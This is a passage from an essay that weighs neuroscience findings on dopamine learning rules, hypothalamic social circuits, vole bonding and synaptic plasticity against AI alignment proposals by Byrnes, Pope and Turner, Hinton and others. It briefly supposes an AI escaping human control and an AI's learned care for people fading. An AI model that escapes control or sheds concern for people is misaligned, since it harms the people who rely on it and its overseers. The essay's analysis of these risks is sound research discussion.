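Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment whose results ANCCR should fail to predict. Mice first learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. Some then also got water at other times, without warning. Others got the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

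The mice that got water without warning licked less when they smelled odor A, and their dopamine response to the odor fell sharply. The mice that got a warning licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell much less.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the animal also learns the value of waiting between trials. The response to odour A is then the value after the odour minus the value just before it. If, to use invented numbers, the value after the odour is always 0.7 and the value of waiting is 0.1 at first, the response is 0.6. If water can arrive at any moment, the value of waiting might rise to 0.4, and the response would fall to 0.3. If an odour always comes before the water, the water is always at least a few seconds away while the animal waits. Later rewards count for less, so the value of waiting might rise only to 0.2, and the response would be 0.5.

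ANCCR doesn't distinguish the two groups in this way. In both, odour A comes before about half of the water deliveries, so looking back from the water leads to about the same conclusion. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced what the mice did. They also trained small artificial networks using temporal-difference errors. Without being given a division of the task into situations, the networks developed one much like the researchers' own and reproduced the main results. This partly answers the complaint that theorists choose whichever situations make their model fit.

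Namboodiri's laboratory replied in January 2026 with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues), which suggests that the mice treated A and C as two versions of the same thing, an odour that brings water. In the group that got warnings, every drop still followed such an odour, which would have protected the association. The paper points out that Qian's mice learned about C unusually quickly, as expected if they were applying what they knew about A. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR to fit a result that its supporters already knew. Namboodiri criticises defenders of the classic account for doing the same.

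The paper's new experiments are stronger evidence. Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sugar water half the time. For one group, all rewards then stopped, and the mice stopped licking. When the rewards returned, these mice licked at tone A again within a few trials, which shows that they had kept the memory. Another group had five days in which tone A brought nothing, then days with only tone B and its rewards. These mice relearned tone B quickly and tone A slowly.

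The second group's memory of A seems to have faded during days when A never sounded. In ANCCR this happens because each reward that A didn't precede weakens the association between A and reward. In the classic account an animal adjusts a cue's value only when it meets the cue, so A should have kept its value. Versions of that account in which the animal stores separate memories for different hidden contexts also predict that the memory would survive. In a related experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons during B's rewards protected the memory of A. Dopamine at a reward therefore appears to affect what an animal believes about cues that were absent.

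### How the brain could compute the error

Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which ran the odour experiment, has also looked for the neurons that calculate the error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) reports that stimulating neurons in the striatum that connect to dopamine neurons made the dopamine neurons fire a burst and then go quiet. Because the inhibition arrives slightly late, the circuit in effect subtracts what the striatum signalled a moment ago from what it signals now, which gives the change in expected reward that the error includes. The same happened in untrained mice, so the circuit seems to be ready before any learning.

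Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Namboodiri thinks this does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the current and previous states. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine.

An earlier experiment from Uchida's laboratory is harder to reconcile with ANCCR. Mice moved through a virtual world towards a reward, and the researchers sometimes teleported them. Dopamine rose briefly when this moved a mouse closer to the reward and fell when it moved the mouse further away, as expected if dopamine tracks changes in value. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, written from Uchida's side of the dispute, reports that ANCCR doesn't produce this pattern, although Jeong and colleagues had said it did.

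Dopamine also often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it knows well. This is awkward for the classic account, because a fully expected reward should cause no error on the way. Some theorists have responded by giving the brain two estimates of value. It learns one slowly from experience and works out the other from a mental map of where the reward is. The error then becomes:

error = reward + γ × (average of both estimates for the new place) − slow estimate for the old place

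Suppose γ is 1 (so later rewards count in full), the slow estimate is still 0 everywhere, and the map gives 0.6 for a place halfway along a track and 1 for a place near the end. The error is 0.3 at the first place and 0.5 at the second, so dopamine climbs. As the slow estimate catches up, the climb should flatten. The climb does flatten in mice that run the same track for many days, and it returns when the rewards change places.

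Namboodiri objects that such repairs produce a different algorithm for each experiment, and that no single version explains all the results. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the brain runs one known algorithm, but it does less to weaken the idea that dopamine neurons compare successive predictions, which the teleport experiments and the circuit both support. Still, the slow relearning of tone A and the effect of longer waits suggest that this comparison is only part of how animals learn from rewards.

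### Errors about other things

Even researchers who accept that dopamine carries a prediction error have mostly given up the idea that all dopamine neurons signal the same value. Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) found that these neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be to increase their firing. A medium-sized reward increased the firing of some neurons, as if it were better than expected, and reduced the firing of others, as if it were worse.

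This can happen if each neuron's prediction responds differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A prediction V that rises by 0.3 of each positive error and falls by 0.1 of each negative one will settle where the two balance:

0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.75. With the two rates swapped, V settles at 0.25. A brain with many such predictions would represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

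Dopamine neurons also differ in what they respond to. In recordings from mice in a virtual maze, some responded to visual cues and others to movement or the demands of the task. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected a simple prediction error to explain these recordings. He and his colleagues now propose that each neuron calculates an error from the limited information it receives, and that only the population as a whole produces a full error. At the tail of the striatum, some dopamine neurons respond to threats rather than rewards.

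What counts as a reward can also change from one moment to the next. Dopamine neurons in male songbirds normally respond to water and to how well the bird has just sung. When a female answers the song, the neurons stop responding to either and respond to her call instead.

Dopamine may also teach an animal that one event follows another without making either seem good. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) activated dopamine neurons in rats that were learning about sequences of cues. The rats learned to associate the earlier cues with what came next, but did not come to value those cues. They should have valued them if this activation had acted as a reward prediction error.

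Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that reflects errors in predicting the animal's own actions, which they call an action prediction error. Mice learned to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine at the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved, and rose less as that movement became more predictable from the sound. This signal strengthens the link between a sound and a movement whenever the two occur together, whether or not the movement is rewarded.

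### Is the brain a reinforcement learner?

Byrnes says that whether the brain does reinforcement learning depends on what the term means. In his view, the brain doesn't use exactly the algorithms that go by that name in current AI papers, but it does do reinforcement learning if the term covers anything with properties like Thorndike's law of effect. Edward Thorndike, an early psychologist, observed that animals tend to repeat actions that have satisfying results. Psychologists were using the term "reinforcement learning" before there was any AI.

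Byrnes mentions a neuroscientist friend who dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" because it suggests that rewards exist in the outside world, when the brain produces them. The friend also thinks it implies that brains maximise a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for steadily less. Byrnes keeps the term because, if someone published a program that learned as the brain does, everyone in AI would call it reinforcement learning.

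Nearly all the findings about dopamine are consistent with the broad definition. ANCCR fits it because an animal that looks back from a reward will still learn to repeat what led to the reward. But because the definition is so broad, it supports only alignment proposals that need nothing more specific.

| Proposal | Needs temporal-difference learning? | Needs a single reward number? | Needs an innate signal that shapes learning? |
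|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's warning | No | No | Yes |
| Byrnes's plan to copy social drives | No | No | Yes |
| Shard theory | No | No | Yes |
| Self-other overlap training | No | No | No |
| Sutskever's argument | No | No | No |
| Inferring human rewards from dopamine | Yes | Largely | Yes |

Byrnes's warning is about a machine whose programmers choose what it finds rewarding. They could use temporal-difference learning even if no animal does, or give the machine several reward numbers instead of one, and in either case they could choose the wrong rewards. The evidence for specialised dopamine neurons slightly supports his theory, because his Thought Assessors would need different training signals for different innate reactions.

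His account of how those assessors learn is more vulnerable to revision, because it is close to temporal-difference learning. If the brain doesn't learn that way, ANCCR offers another way for Maya to learn to feel ashamed before Helen frowns. Under ANCCR, once Helen's frown is meaningful to Maya, her brain looks back from the frown to the wrong sign.

The plan to copy human social drives has a less obvious weakness, because the same rewards can have different effects under different learning rules. Suppose engineers identify two human social rewards and give an AI a reward of 1 for each. One comes from smiles, which occur every minute, and the other from relieving someone's distress, which happens every ten minutes. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, after an hour the cues that precede smiles have a value of 0.998 and those that precede relief have a value of 0.47. Under the rule that Burke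 and colleagues found in mice, the two values would be about equal. The gap closes with more training, since both values approach 1, but it could last if the AI spends its early training seeking smiles and so meets fewer people in distress. Engineers who copy a human reward function might therefore also have to copy how people learn from it.

Sutskever's argument doesn't mention dopamine, and AE Studio's training method uses no rewards when applied to language models. Byrnes's objection to the idea that empathy arises by default also holds under a different learning rule. A baby that looks back from the pleasure of a hug will find that it was the one being hugged, so it should still learn that hugs its brother receives bring it no pleasure.

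Mineault and colleagues' proposal would be weakened most if dopamine does not carry a reward prediction error, though only in its method of inferring reward from dopamine recordings. A researcher who used this method on the mice that received sugar water at random times would conclude that the water was becoming more rewarding, although their licking suggests that they valued it from the start. A researcher who applied it to a person's response to a stranger in need could confuse how much the person cares with how familiar the situation is. Recording only a few dopamine neurons would add another source of error, because the researcher might choose optimistic ones or ones that respond mainly to movement.

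### Shards, rewards and habits

Shard theory fits retrospective learning well, because credit assignment in Pope and Turner's juice example already works backwards from a reward. But a shard's strength may not depend simply on how often it has led to reward. For example, fifty sips of juice in an hour might strengthen the juice-shard no more than six would.

The slow relearning of tone A may mean that rewards weaken the memory of cues that didn't precede them. Pope and Turner hope that good values, once formed, will help to preserve themselves. But if this effect applies to values, a value could fade while nothing activates it, because the same reward keeps coming from elsewhere. An AI that learned early to enjoy helping people might lose that enjoyment if it later earned the same reward for many other things. The evidence so far comes from simple cues and not from anything as complex as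 a person's values, so it is only a reason to test for the effect in machines.

Action prediction errors pose a different problem, because Pope and Turner define shards as products of past rewards. In the simplest model, each repetition strengthens the habit of responding to a situation in a particular way:

increase in habit strength = α × (1 − habit strength)

This formula has the same form as the one for the tone's value, with the action in place of the reward. If α is 0.1, the strength reaches 0.995 after 50 repetitions, even if none of them brings a reward. Greenstreet and colleagues found that a mouse can't learn from such errors which action brings a reward. It has to learn that from reward prediction errors first, and repetition then makes the behaviour more stable.

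Shard theory could accept this by treating rewards as the origin of most shards and repetition as one thing that maintains them. This would help explain why learned behaviour outlasts its rewards, and so support the claim that learners don't simply pursue reward. But it would weaken the hope that designers can control an AI's values by choosing its rewards. Anything that made the AI repeat an action, such as imitation or a restriction on its other options, could also leave a lasting influence.

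It would also weaken the human evidence that rewards produce lasting values, because a habit isn't a value. Someone who drives to work every weekday may take the same road on a Saturday when she meant to visit a friend. The habit affects what she does in a particular context, as a shard would, but she doesn't want to be at the office and turns round as soon as she notices. Some of the decent behaviour that people keep up for years may also be habit. A child whose parents insist on "thank you" thousands of times may say it for life without feeling grateful. If an AI learned kindness this way, it might behave well in familiar situations but have no reason to look for a kind action in a new one.

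## Are social drives built into a few old circuits?

Whatever learning rule the brain uses, something has to make Helen's frown feel bad to Maya. Byrnes traces kindness, shame and loyalty back to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which neuroscientists could in principle find and engineers could imitate. His view combines three claims, that people have innate social drives, that the circuits for them are in these two structures, and that the circuits are simple enough to copy. Evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

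Most of the evidence comes from rodents, because researchers can switch chosen groups of neurons on and off much more freely in mice and rats than in people.

### Many kinds of cell in small regions

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cells from 92 places in the mouse brain. They sorted the cells into 4,998 types, 97% of them neurons, and counted how many types it takes to make up 95% of the cells they mapped in each region. The number was highest in the midbrain (the top of the brainstem), followed by the hypothalamus and then the rest of the brainstem.

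Marblestone argues in Asterisk that we should expect this if Byrnes's theory is right. A region that learns can reuse a few cell types, but a region full of specific instincts needs special parts for each one.

Another atlas supports the pattern. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reported 5,322 cell types in the mouse brain. The lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, had more types of neuron than the upper part, but they were more closely related to one another. If closely related types do nearly the same job, the raw count exaggerates the difference between the two parts.

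The atlases also can't show what the cells are for. The hypothalamus and brainstem control breathing, sleep, body temperature and hunger, so they would need many kinds of cell even in an animal that lived alone. The atlases make it more plausible that these regions contain a lot of innate detail, but they aren't evidence that much of that detail is social.

### A circuit for loneliness

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found more direct evidence. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer the mice had been apart, the more time they spent together when they met again. After five days apart, an hour together satisfied them. Hunger similarly grows without food and fades after a meal.

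The researchers then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when it had company. Others did the reverse. The team used light to control both groups:

- Switching on the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. Mice also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that it felt unpleasant.
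- Switching off the isolation neurons made lonely mice less eager for company.
- Switching on the reunion neurons also made lonely mice less eager for company, and mice preferred the place where this happened.
- Switching off the reunion neurons did not make mice seek more contact, perhaps because the method missed some of the neurons or because other circuits do the same job.

This is strong evidence that a small group of cells in the hypothalamus can drive a social need. However, the circuit seems to detect company mainly through touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider still became lonely. Isolated mice that ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth were less eager for company afterwards, and the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons recorded. An exact copy of this circuit in an AI would therefore produce a social need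 that soft cloth could partly satisfy.

A need for company is also different from concern for one's companions. A lonely mouse may look for its sister without caring how she feels. People seem to have a similar need. Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 people spend ten hours alone, and afterwards pictures of people socialising activated a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain, much as pictures of food did after ten hours of fasting. But this doesn't show that the same hypothalamic cells are responsible in people, or that the need makes people care about their companions.

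### Parental care and play

Parental care is closer to kindness, because it benefits another animal. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. In 2014, Zheng Wu and colleagues in Dulac's laboratory used light to activate neurons in the preoptic area that produce a chemical called galanin, and the males groomed the pups instead. Destroying these neurons in females disrupted their care of pups.

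Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018) later found that the galanin neurons connect to about 20 other areas. One branch of these connections promotes grooming, another makes mice work harder to reach pups, and a third reduces their interest in other adults. The preoptic area therefore seems to coordinate parenting but not to carry out all of it. The males' usual behaviour also shows that one brain can contain circuits for both caring for the young and killing them, so researchers need to know what determines which behaviour occurs.

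In Byrnes's theory of play and laughter, the hypothalamus contains circuits that trigger laughter when an animal detects signs of mild danger but has no other reason to think it is in serious trouble, as when someone tickles it. Predictors such as his Thought Assessors could then extend the reaction to jokes. Marblestone writes that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats.

In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) studied the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain. They looked beneath the cortex because rats still play after their cortex is removed. When the team used a drug to block the periaqueductal grey in four rats, the rats chased the experimenter's hand less and made fewer of the high-pitched calls that accompany play.

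The researchers also recorded 85 neurons in five rats. The neurons that fired strongly during both tickling and chasing were mostly in one strip of the region, and they fired less in conditions that made the rats anxious. Tickling and chasing involve very different sensations and movements, so these neurons probably respond to playfulness itself.

The effect of anxiety fits Byrnes's theory, but Marblestone claims more than the experiment showed. The neurons are in the midbrain, whereas Byrnes places his detector in the hypothalamus. The team also did not test whether the neurons combine signs of danger with signs of safety.

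*Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* reports that rats with little play experience responded to tickling as positively as other rats did. It suggests that enjoying tickling may be largely innate, while taking turns with a playmate may need early practice.

*When laughter arrests speech* found in brain scans that tickling people activates the hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey, along with several areas of the cortex. Scans of this kind can't show which area starts the reaction. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* concludes that researchers still know very little about how tickling works in the human brain.

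### From rodents to human morality

The neuroscientist Björn Merker (2007) described children born with almost no cortex who smile, laugh and respond to familiar people. Some basic social reactions therefore seem to need little or no cortex and might come from the regions beneath it.

But Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes, yet they lied, stole, showed little guilt and reasoned poorly about moral problems. Byrnes can explain this because he thinks the cortex has to learn what the innate drives apply to. Even so, an undamaged hypothalamus and brainstem are not enough for ordinary human morality.

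The rodent evidence is less directly relevant to loyalty and shame than to play or loneliness. Maya's shame depends on what she believes Helen thinks of her, and none of these experiments tested whether a mouse cares about its reputation.

### Old brains and whole brains

People sometimes defend the idea of instincts in deep structures by appealing to Paul MacLean's discredited theory of the triune brain. MacLean put the hypothalamus in a middle layer with the hippocampus and amygdala, and the striatum in the bottom layer with the brainstem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes objects that these groupings match neither what the regions do nor how they develop in the embryo. He divides the regions differently, into two subsystems, and sees a similar division in fruit flies, where smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to a separate region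 called the lateral horn.

The failure of the triune theory therefore doesn't count against his model, but it removes the tempting argument that a drive is simple because it comes from an old part of the brain. The hypothalamus has kept evolving, and closely related species of vole differ in whether they form lasting pairs.

A more recent challenge comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that in September 2025 published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen, and received water when they chose correctly. Responses to the pattern began mainly in visual areas, but many areas showed activity related to the mouse's choice, including parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Responses to the reward were also widespread.

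These results are evidence against the idea that separate parts of the brain handle reward and decisions, but they don't show that reward signals originate everywhere. Researchers would also find responses to reward in many places if a small group of neurons produced a signal that trained much of the brain. Some of the activity may also have come from licking up the water. Finding the source of a social drive therefore requires switching neurons on and off, as Liu and colleagues did, as well as recording them.

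### Are emotions innate?

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, disputes that emotions such as fear and anger have their own innate circuits. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constructs emotions by using learned concepts to make sense of bodily sensations. A person might experience a racing heart as fear on a dark street and as excitement at a concert.

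Barrett's main evidence is that each emotion varies widely. In the studies she reviews, angry people scowl only about a third of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. In 2012, Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues reviewed brain-imaging studies and found no region that responded consistently to one emotion and to no other.

On the other side, Paul Ekman found in the 1960s that people in an isolated part of New Guinea matched photographs of faces to emotional stories much as Westerners did. Animal experiments also point to specific circuits. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues activated neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice, which then attacked females and even an inflated glove. Barrett replies that attacking is a behaviour, and that a person can attack without anger or be angry without attacking.

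Byrnes accepts part of her argument. He says nobody expects each English emotion word to match one innate circuit. If shame is a learned category that draws on several innate reactions, that hardly weakens his position. But an engineer who studied a complete map of the hypothalamus would then find no part that corresponds to shame, only parts that produce the reactions people have learned to group under that word.

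A bolder version of Barrett's view does threaten Byrnes's plan. Shir Atzil, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Growing a Social Brain* (2018) that babies may not need innate social drives. A baby can't feed, warm or calm itself. Caregivers do all of this, so the baby learns to value people.

The mouse experiments are some evidence against this, because adult mice with enough food still became lonely, and the same genetically identifiable type of cell was responsible in two strains. But the mice had grown up with companions, so the experiments don't rule out that learning shaped what the cells respond to.

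### Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors

Prairie voles show how a well-supported claim about a social drive can fail. For decades, neuroscientists thought these voles could form lasting pairs only if their brains responded to the hormone oxytocin. Drugs that blocked the oxytocin receptor prevented bonding, and infusions of oxytocin led voles to bond without mating. The nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that responds to rewards, also has far more of these receptors in prairie voles than in related species.

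Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by editing the receptor's gene. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that none had working receptors. Each vole then lived with an unfamiliar mate for a week. When the researchers let it choose between its partner and a stranger, it spent more time huddling with its partner, as normal voles do. Most also attacked strangers, though this was less clear in males of one line.

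The voles also cared for their young. This was surprising because mice without the receptor can't release milk, and all their pups die. Some of the voles' pups survived to weaning, but they were fewer and lighter than usual.

Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations. The drugs in earlier experiments may also have affected other receptors. Voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop a way to compensate. Oxytocin may also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a similar hormone, so that either receptor is enough.

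Later experiments found that the oxytocin receptor still matters. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested voles after shorter periods together. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as the bond formed.

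| Voles without the receptor | Time with partner | Did they prefer the partner? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | 6 hours | No | Sharma and colleagues |
| Females | 6 hours | Yes | Long and colleagues |
| Females | 1 day | Yes | Sharma and colleagues |
| Males | 5 days | No | Sharma and colleagues |
| Males | 5 days | 5 of 9 did, but 3 preferred the stranger | Long and colleagues |
| Males | 7 days | Yes | Sharma and colleagues |

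In these experiments, normal females preferred their partner after 6 hours, and normal males did after 5 days. The two studies come from the same laboratory, but their results differ for females at 6 hours and for how females without the receptor treat strange males. Sharma and colleagues found that these females were friendlier to strange males than normal females were, while Long and colleagues found that they tended to keep away. The groups were small, so neither result is secure.

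Friendship among prairie voles also seems to depend on the oxytocin receptor. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, voles without the receptor were slower to befriend others of their own sex and quickly lost interest in a friend when new voles arrived. They pressed a lever about as often to reach a stranger as to reach a friend. Zoe Donaldson, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the research, cautioned that nobody knows how much the brain compensates when an animal lacks a gene from the start.

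A simple model shows how the receptor could matter without being essential. Suppose a bond forms at a speed that depends on the receptor and on everything else that contributes:

days needed to bond = 1 ÷ (contribution of the receptor + contribution of everything else)

If the receptor contributes 3 and everything else contributes 1, a normal vole bonds in 6 hours and a vole without the receptor takes 24. These numbers are invented, but they resemble what Sharma and colleagues found in females. An experimenter who tested both kinds of vole after a week would see no difference.

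### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told the Ai4 conference that developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He expects AI to become much more intelligent than people and doubts people can keep it submissive. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He thinks an AI with this instinct would not want to remove it, because it would not want people to die. He admitted he didn't know how to build such a system.

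If Hinton only means that a powerful mind can care about a weaker one, mothers would prove his point whether their care came from galanin neurons, learning or both. But the example is weaker than it looks, because mothers and babies evolved together, mothers can't rewrite their own brains, and most babies grow up to be as capable as their parents.

Hinton also assumes that maternal instinct is reliable and has the right target, but real maternal care is often selective. A ewe bonds with her own lamb within hours of birth and then butts other lambs away. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented that mothers with too little support abandoned their babies in many societies. An AI would have to care about billions of people who are not its children, even when doing so set back its other goals.

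Parental care doesn't depend entirely on giving birth, which helps Hinton's case. Eyal Abraham and colleagues (2014) found that fathers who raised babies without a mother had amygdala activity similar to that of mothers. Looking after a baby may therefore change a parent's brain. If so, engineers would have to reproduce some of that experience as well as an instinct.

Other AI researchers objected to the goal itself. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her concern is reasonable, since loving parents often overrule their children. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun saw the idea as a simpler version of his own proposal to design AI systems that can only pursue goals people give them, within built-in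 limits that include empathy. LeCun's version doesn't require copying a mother's brain, but someone would still have to work out how to program empathy.

### What engineers would have to copy

An engineer who relied on the earlier vole research might have tried to make an AI form attachments by imitating only the oxytocin signal. That AI would have lacked whatever lets voles without the oxytocin receptor bond. Byrnes's plan doesn't depend on oxytocin, and other innate circuits may explain how these voles bond, but an engineer could make the same mistake with any single circuit Byrnes hopes to find.

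Redundant circuits are hard to find because switching off one may have no visible effect. With 10 candidate circuits, researchers would need 10 experiments to test each one alone and another 45 to test every pair. Redundancy might also help make human kindness durable. If so, an AI with a copy of only one circuit could lose its concern for people more easily than a person would.

If the drives are spread across many regions, a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave some of them out. Engineers wouldn't have to reproduce the brain's layout in software, but they would have to understand what all the parts do together. Byrnes concedes that the circuitry could be "a frightfully complicated mess", and that researchers might fail to work it out in the time between the first AGI and the first one to escape control. This makes his plan less promising. It also makes his warning more urgent,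 because developers are more likely to leave out drives they can't copy.

Complicated drives would also be a problem for shard theory. Pope and Turner treat people as evidence that crude rewards can produce good values. If the circuits behind parental care and friendship turn out to be complicated, then human rewards are not crude, and people are weaker evidence that a simple reward signal would be enough to give an AI good values.

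If social drives are largely learned, as Atzil and Barrett suggest, copying the brain's innate rewards would not be enough to make an AI care about people. A baby learns to value people because it needs them for food, warmth and comfort, and an AI needs none of these. Engineers would have to make the AI depend on people some other way during its early training, then check whether it still cared about them once it could manage without them.

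## Does it matter how the brain's synapses learn?

An AI with an exact copy of human social drives might still learn different values than humans do, as the effect of longer waits between rewards suggested. Its values could also depend on which connections in its network a reward changes. Neuroscientists disagree about the rule by which the brain's connections, called synapses, change.

### Credit assignment and backpropagation

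Credit assignment means working out which connections should change after a good or bad outcome. It is hardest in networks with several layers, where an early connection affects the output only through later ones.

Nearly all modern AI systems solve this problem with backpropagation. Consider a tiny network that sees a river and predicts the sound of water. An input x reaches a hidden neuron through a connection of strength w, and the hidden neuron reaches the output through a connection of strength a:

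activity of hidden neuron, h = w × x

prediction = a × h

The error is the true value minus the prediction. With a learning rate α, the program then changes both connections:

change in a = α × error × h

change in w = α × error × a × x

The second formula contains *a* because *w* affects the prediction only through *a*. In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates a separate correction for each connection.

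A brain would struggle to carry out backpropagation literally, because a synapse would need information about the strength of a different synapse. Neurons send signals in one direction, so the brain would need return connections with matching strengths, as the 2026 review *Local processors* explains. Brains also keep perceiving and acting while they learn. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that a program has to finish its prediction before it starts the corrections, and has to store the whole network's activity in the meantime. The survey traces such objections back to Francis Crick.

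Despite these objections, models show that a brain could approximate backpropagation, though they do not show that any brain does. In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, simulated neurons developed suitable return connections by themselves, and their network learned about as well as one whose programmers had copied the forward conndection strengths to the return connections. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model circuit that learns continuously and has some neurons dedicated to representing errors. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, no biologically plausible alternative yet matches backpropagation in both scale and generality.

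### Settling before learning

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that the brain learns by a different principle from backpropagation. Its example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it smells the salmon but can't hear the water. Backpropagation would weaken the connection that both predictions share, so the bear would also expect the smell of salmon less, even though it had predicted that smell correctly.

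In the alternative, called prospective configuration, the network's activity changes before its connections do. The activity settles into a compromise between what the river led the bear to expect and what the bear sensed. The connections then change to make that activity more likely next time. As the hidden neuron becomes less active, the prediction of salmon starts to fall too low, so the connection to the smell strengthens to compensate.

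A network with one hidden neuron can illustrate the difference. Suppose the input and all three connections start at 1, so the bear expects a sound of 1 and a smell of 1, but the true values are 0 and 1. In prospective configuration the hidden neuron settles at an activity of 2/3, where the sum of the squared mismatches is smallest. With learning rates of 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration, both rules teach the bear about the same amount about the sound:

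| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 1 | 1 |
| After one lesson, backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one lesson, prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

In larger simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration did better than backpropagation when a network had few examples, had to learn after each one, or had to alternate between tasks. But settling the network's activity takes a lot of computation on ordinary hardware.

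They also simulated an earlier experiment in which people chose between two options while lying in a brain scanner. One option paid off more often, and occasionally the two options swapped payoff rates. After an unrewarded choice, a signal of expected reward in the prefrontal cortex fell if the person chose the same option again, but rose if the person switched. Losing on one option had apparently raised the expected value of the other. A small network reproduced this when trained with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation.

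This evidence is indirect because the researchers fitted a model to old data and did not record from synapses. More abstract theories, in which people infer which option is currently better, had already explained the result. A larger network with a memory might also learn the pattern through backpropagation.

### Watching synapses change

Randall O'Reilly thinks the cortex does approximate backpropagation. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes that the cortex first settles on a prediction and then registers the outcome, in a cycle of about a fifth of a second. The error is the change in activity between the two, so the brain needs no separate neurons to represent it. Connections running in both directions spread the change through the network, and each synapse follows a simple rule:

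change in strength = (sender × receiver, at outcome) − (sender × receiver, at prediction)

If both neurons go from an activity of 1 to 2, the result is 4 − 1 = 3, and the synapse strengthens. If they go from 2 to 1, it weakens by the same amount. If both stay at 2, nothing changes. The older "Hebbian" idea, that neurons which fire together strengthen their connection, predicts the largest increase in that last case.

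Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the rule in slices of mouse brain (*Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, 2026). They stimulated both sides of a connection ten times, for a fifth of a second each time. Half an hour later, the response at the synapse was 42% larger if activity had risen halfway through, and 27% smaller if it had fallen. Steady activity produced no reliable change, even at the high level.

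This fits O'Reilly's rule well, but the slices came from the hippocampus and his theory is about the cortex. The experimenters also supplied the rise and fall themselves. Nobody has shown that synapses in a living cortex receive a prediction and then an outcome in this way.

Other experiments suggest that the cortex uses more than one learning rule. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on apical dendrites, the branches that reach towards the brain's surface, tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours. Synapses on basal dendrites, which stay near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they were active when the whole neuron fired. Stopping the neurons from firing reduced strengthening in basal synapses but not in apical ones. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking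 study uncovers how our brain learns*, Komiyama concludes that single neurons "perform distinct computations in parallel".

Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found a similar split. After mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it grew in the outermost apical branches of neurons in the auditory cortex, but not in the basal branches. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes another rule in the hippocampus, where one strong event in a dendrite can strengthen inputs that were active seconds earlier or later, without repetition.

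### Teaching signals for single neurons

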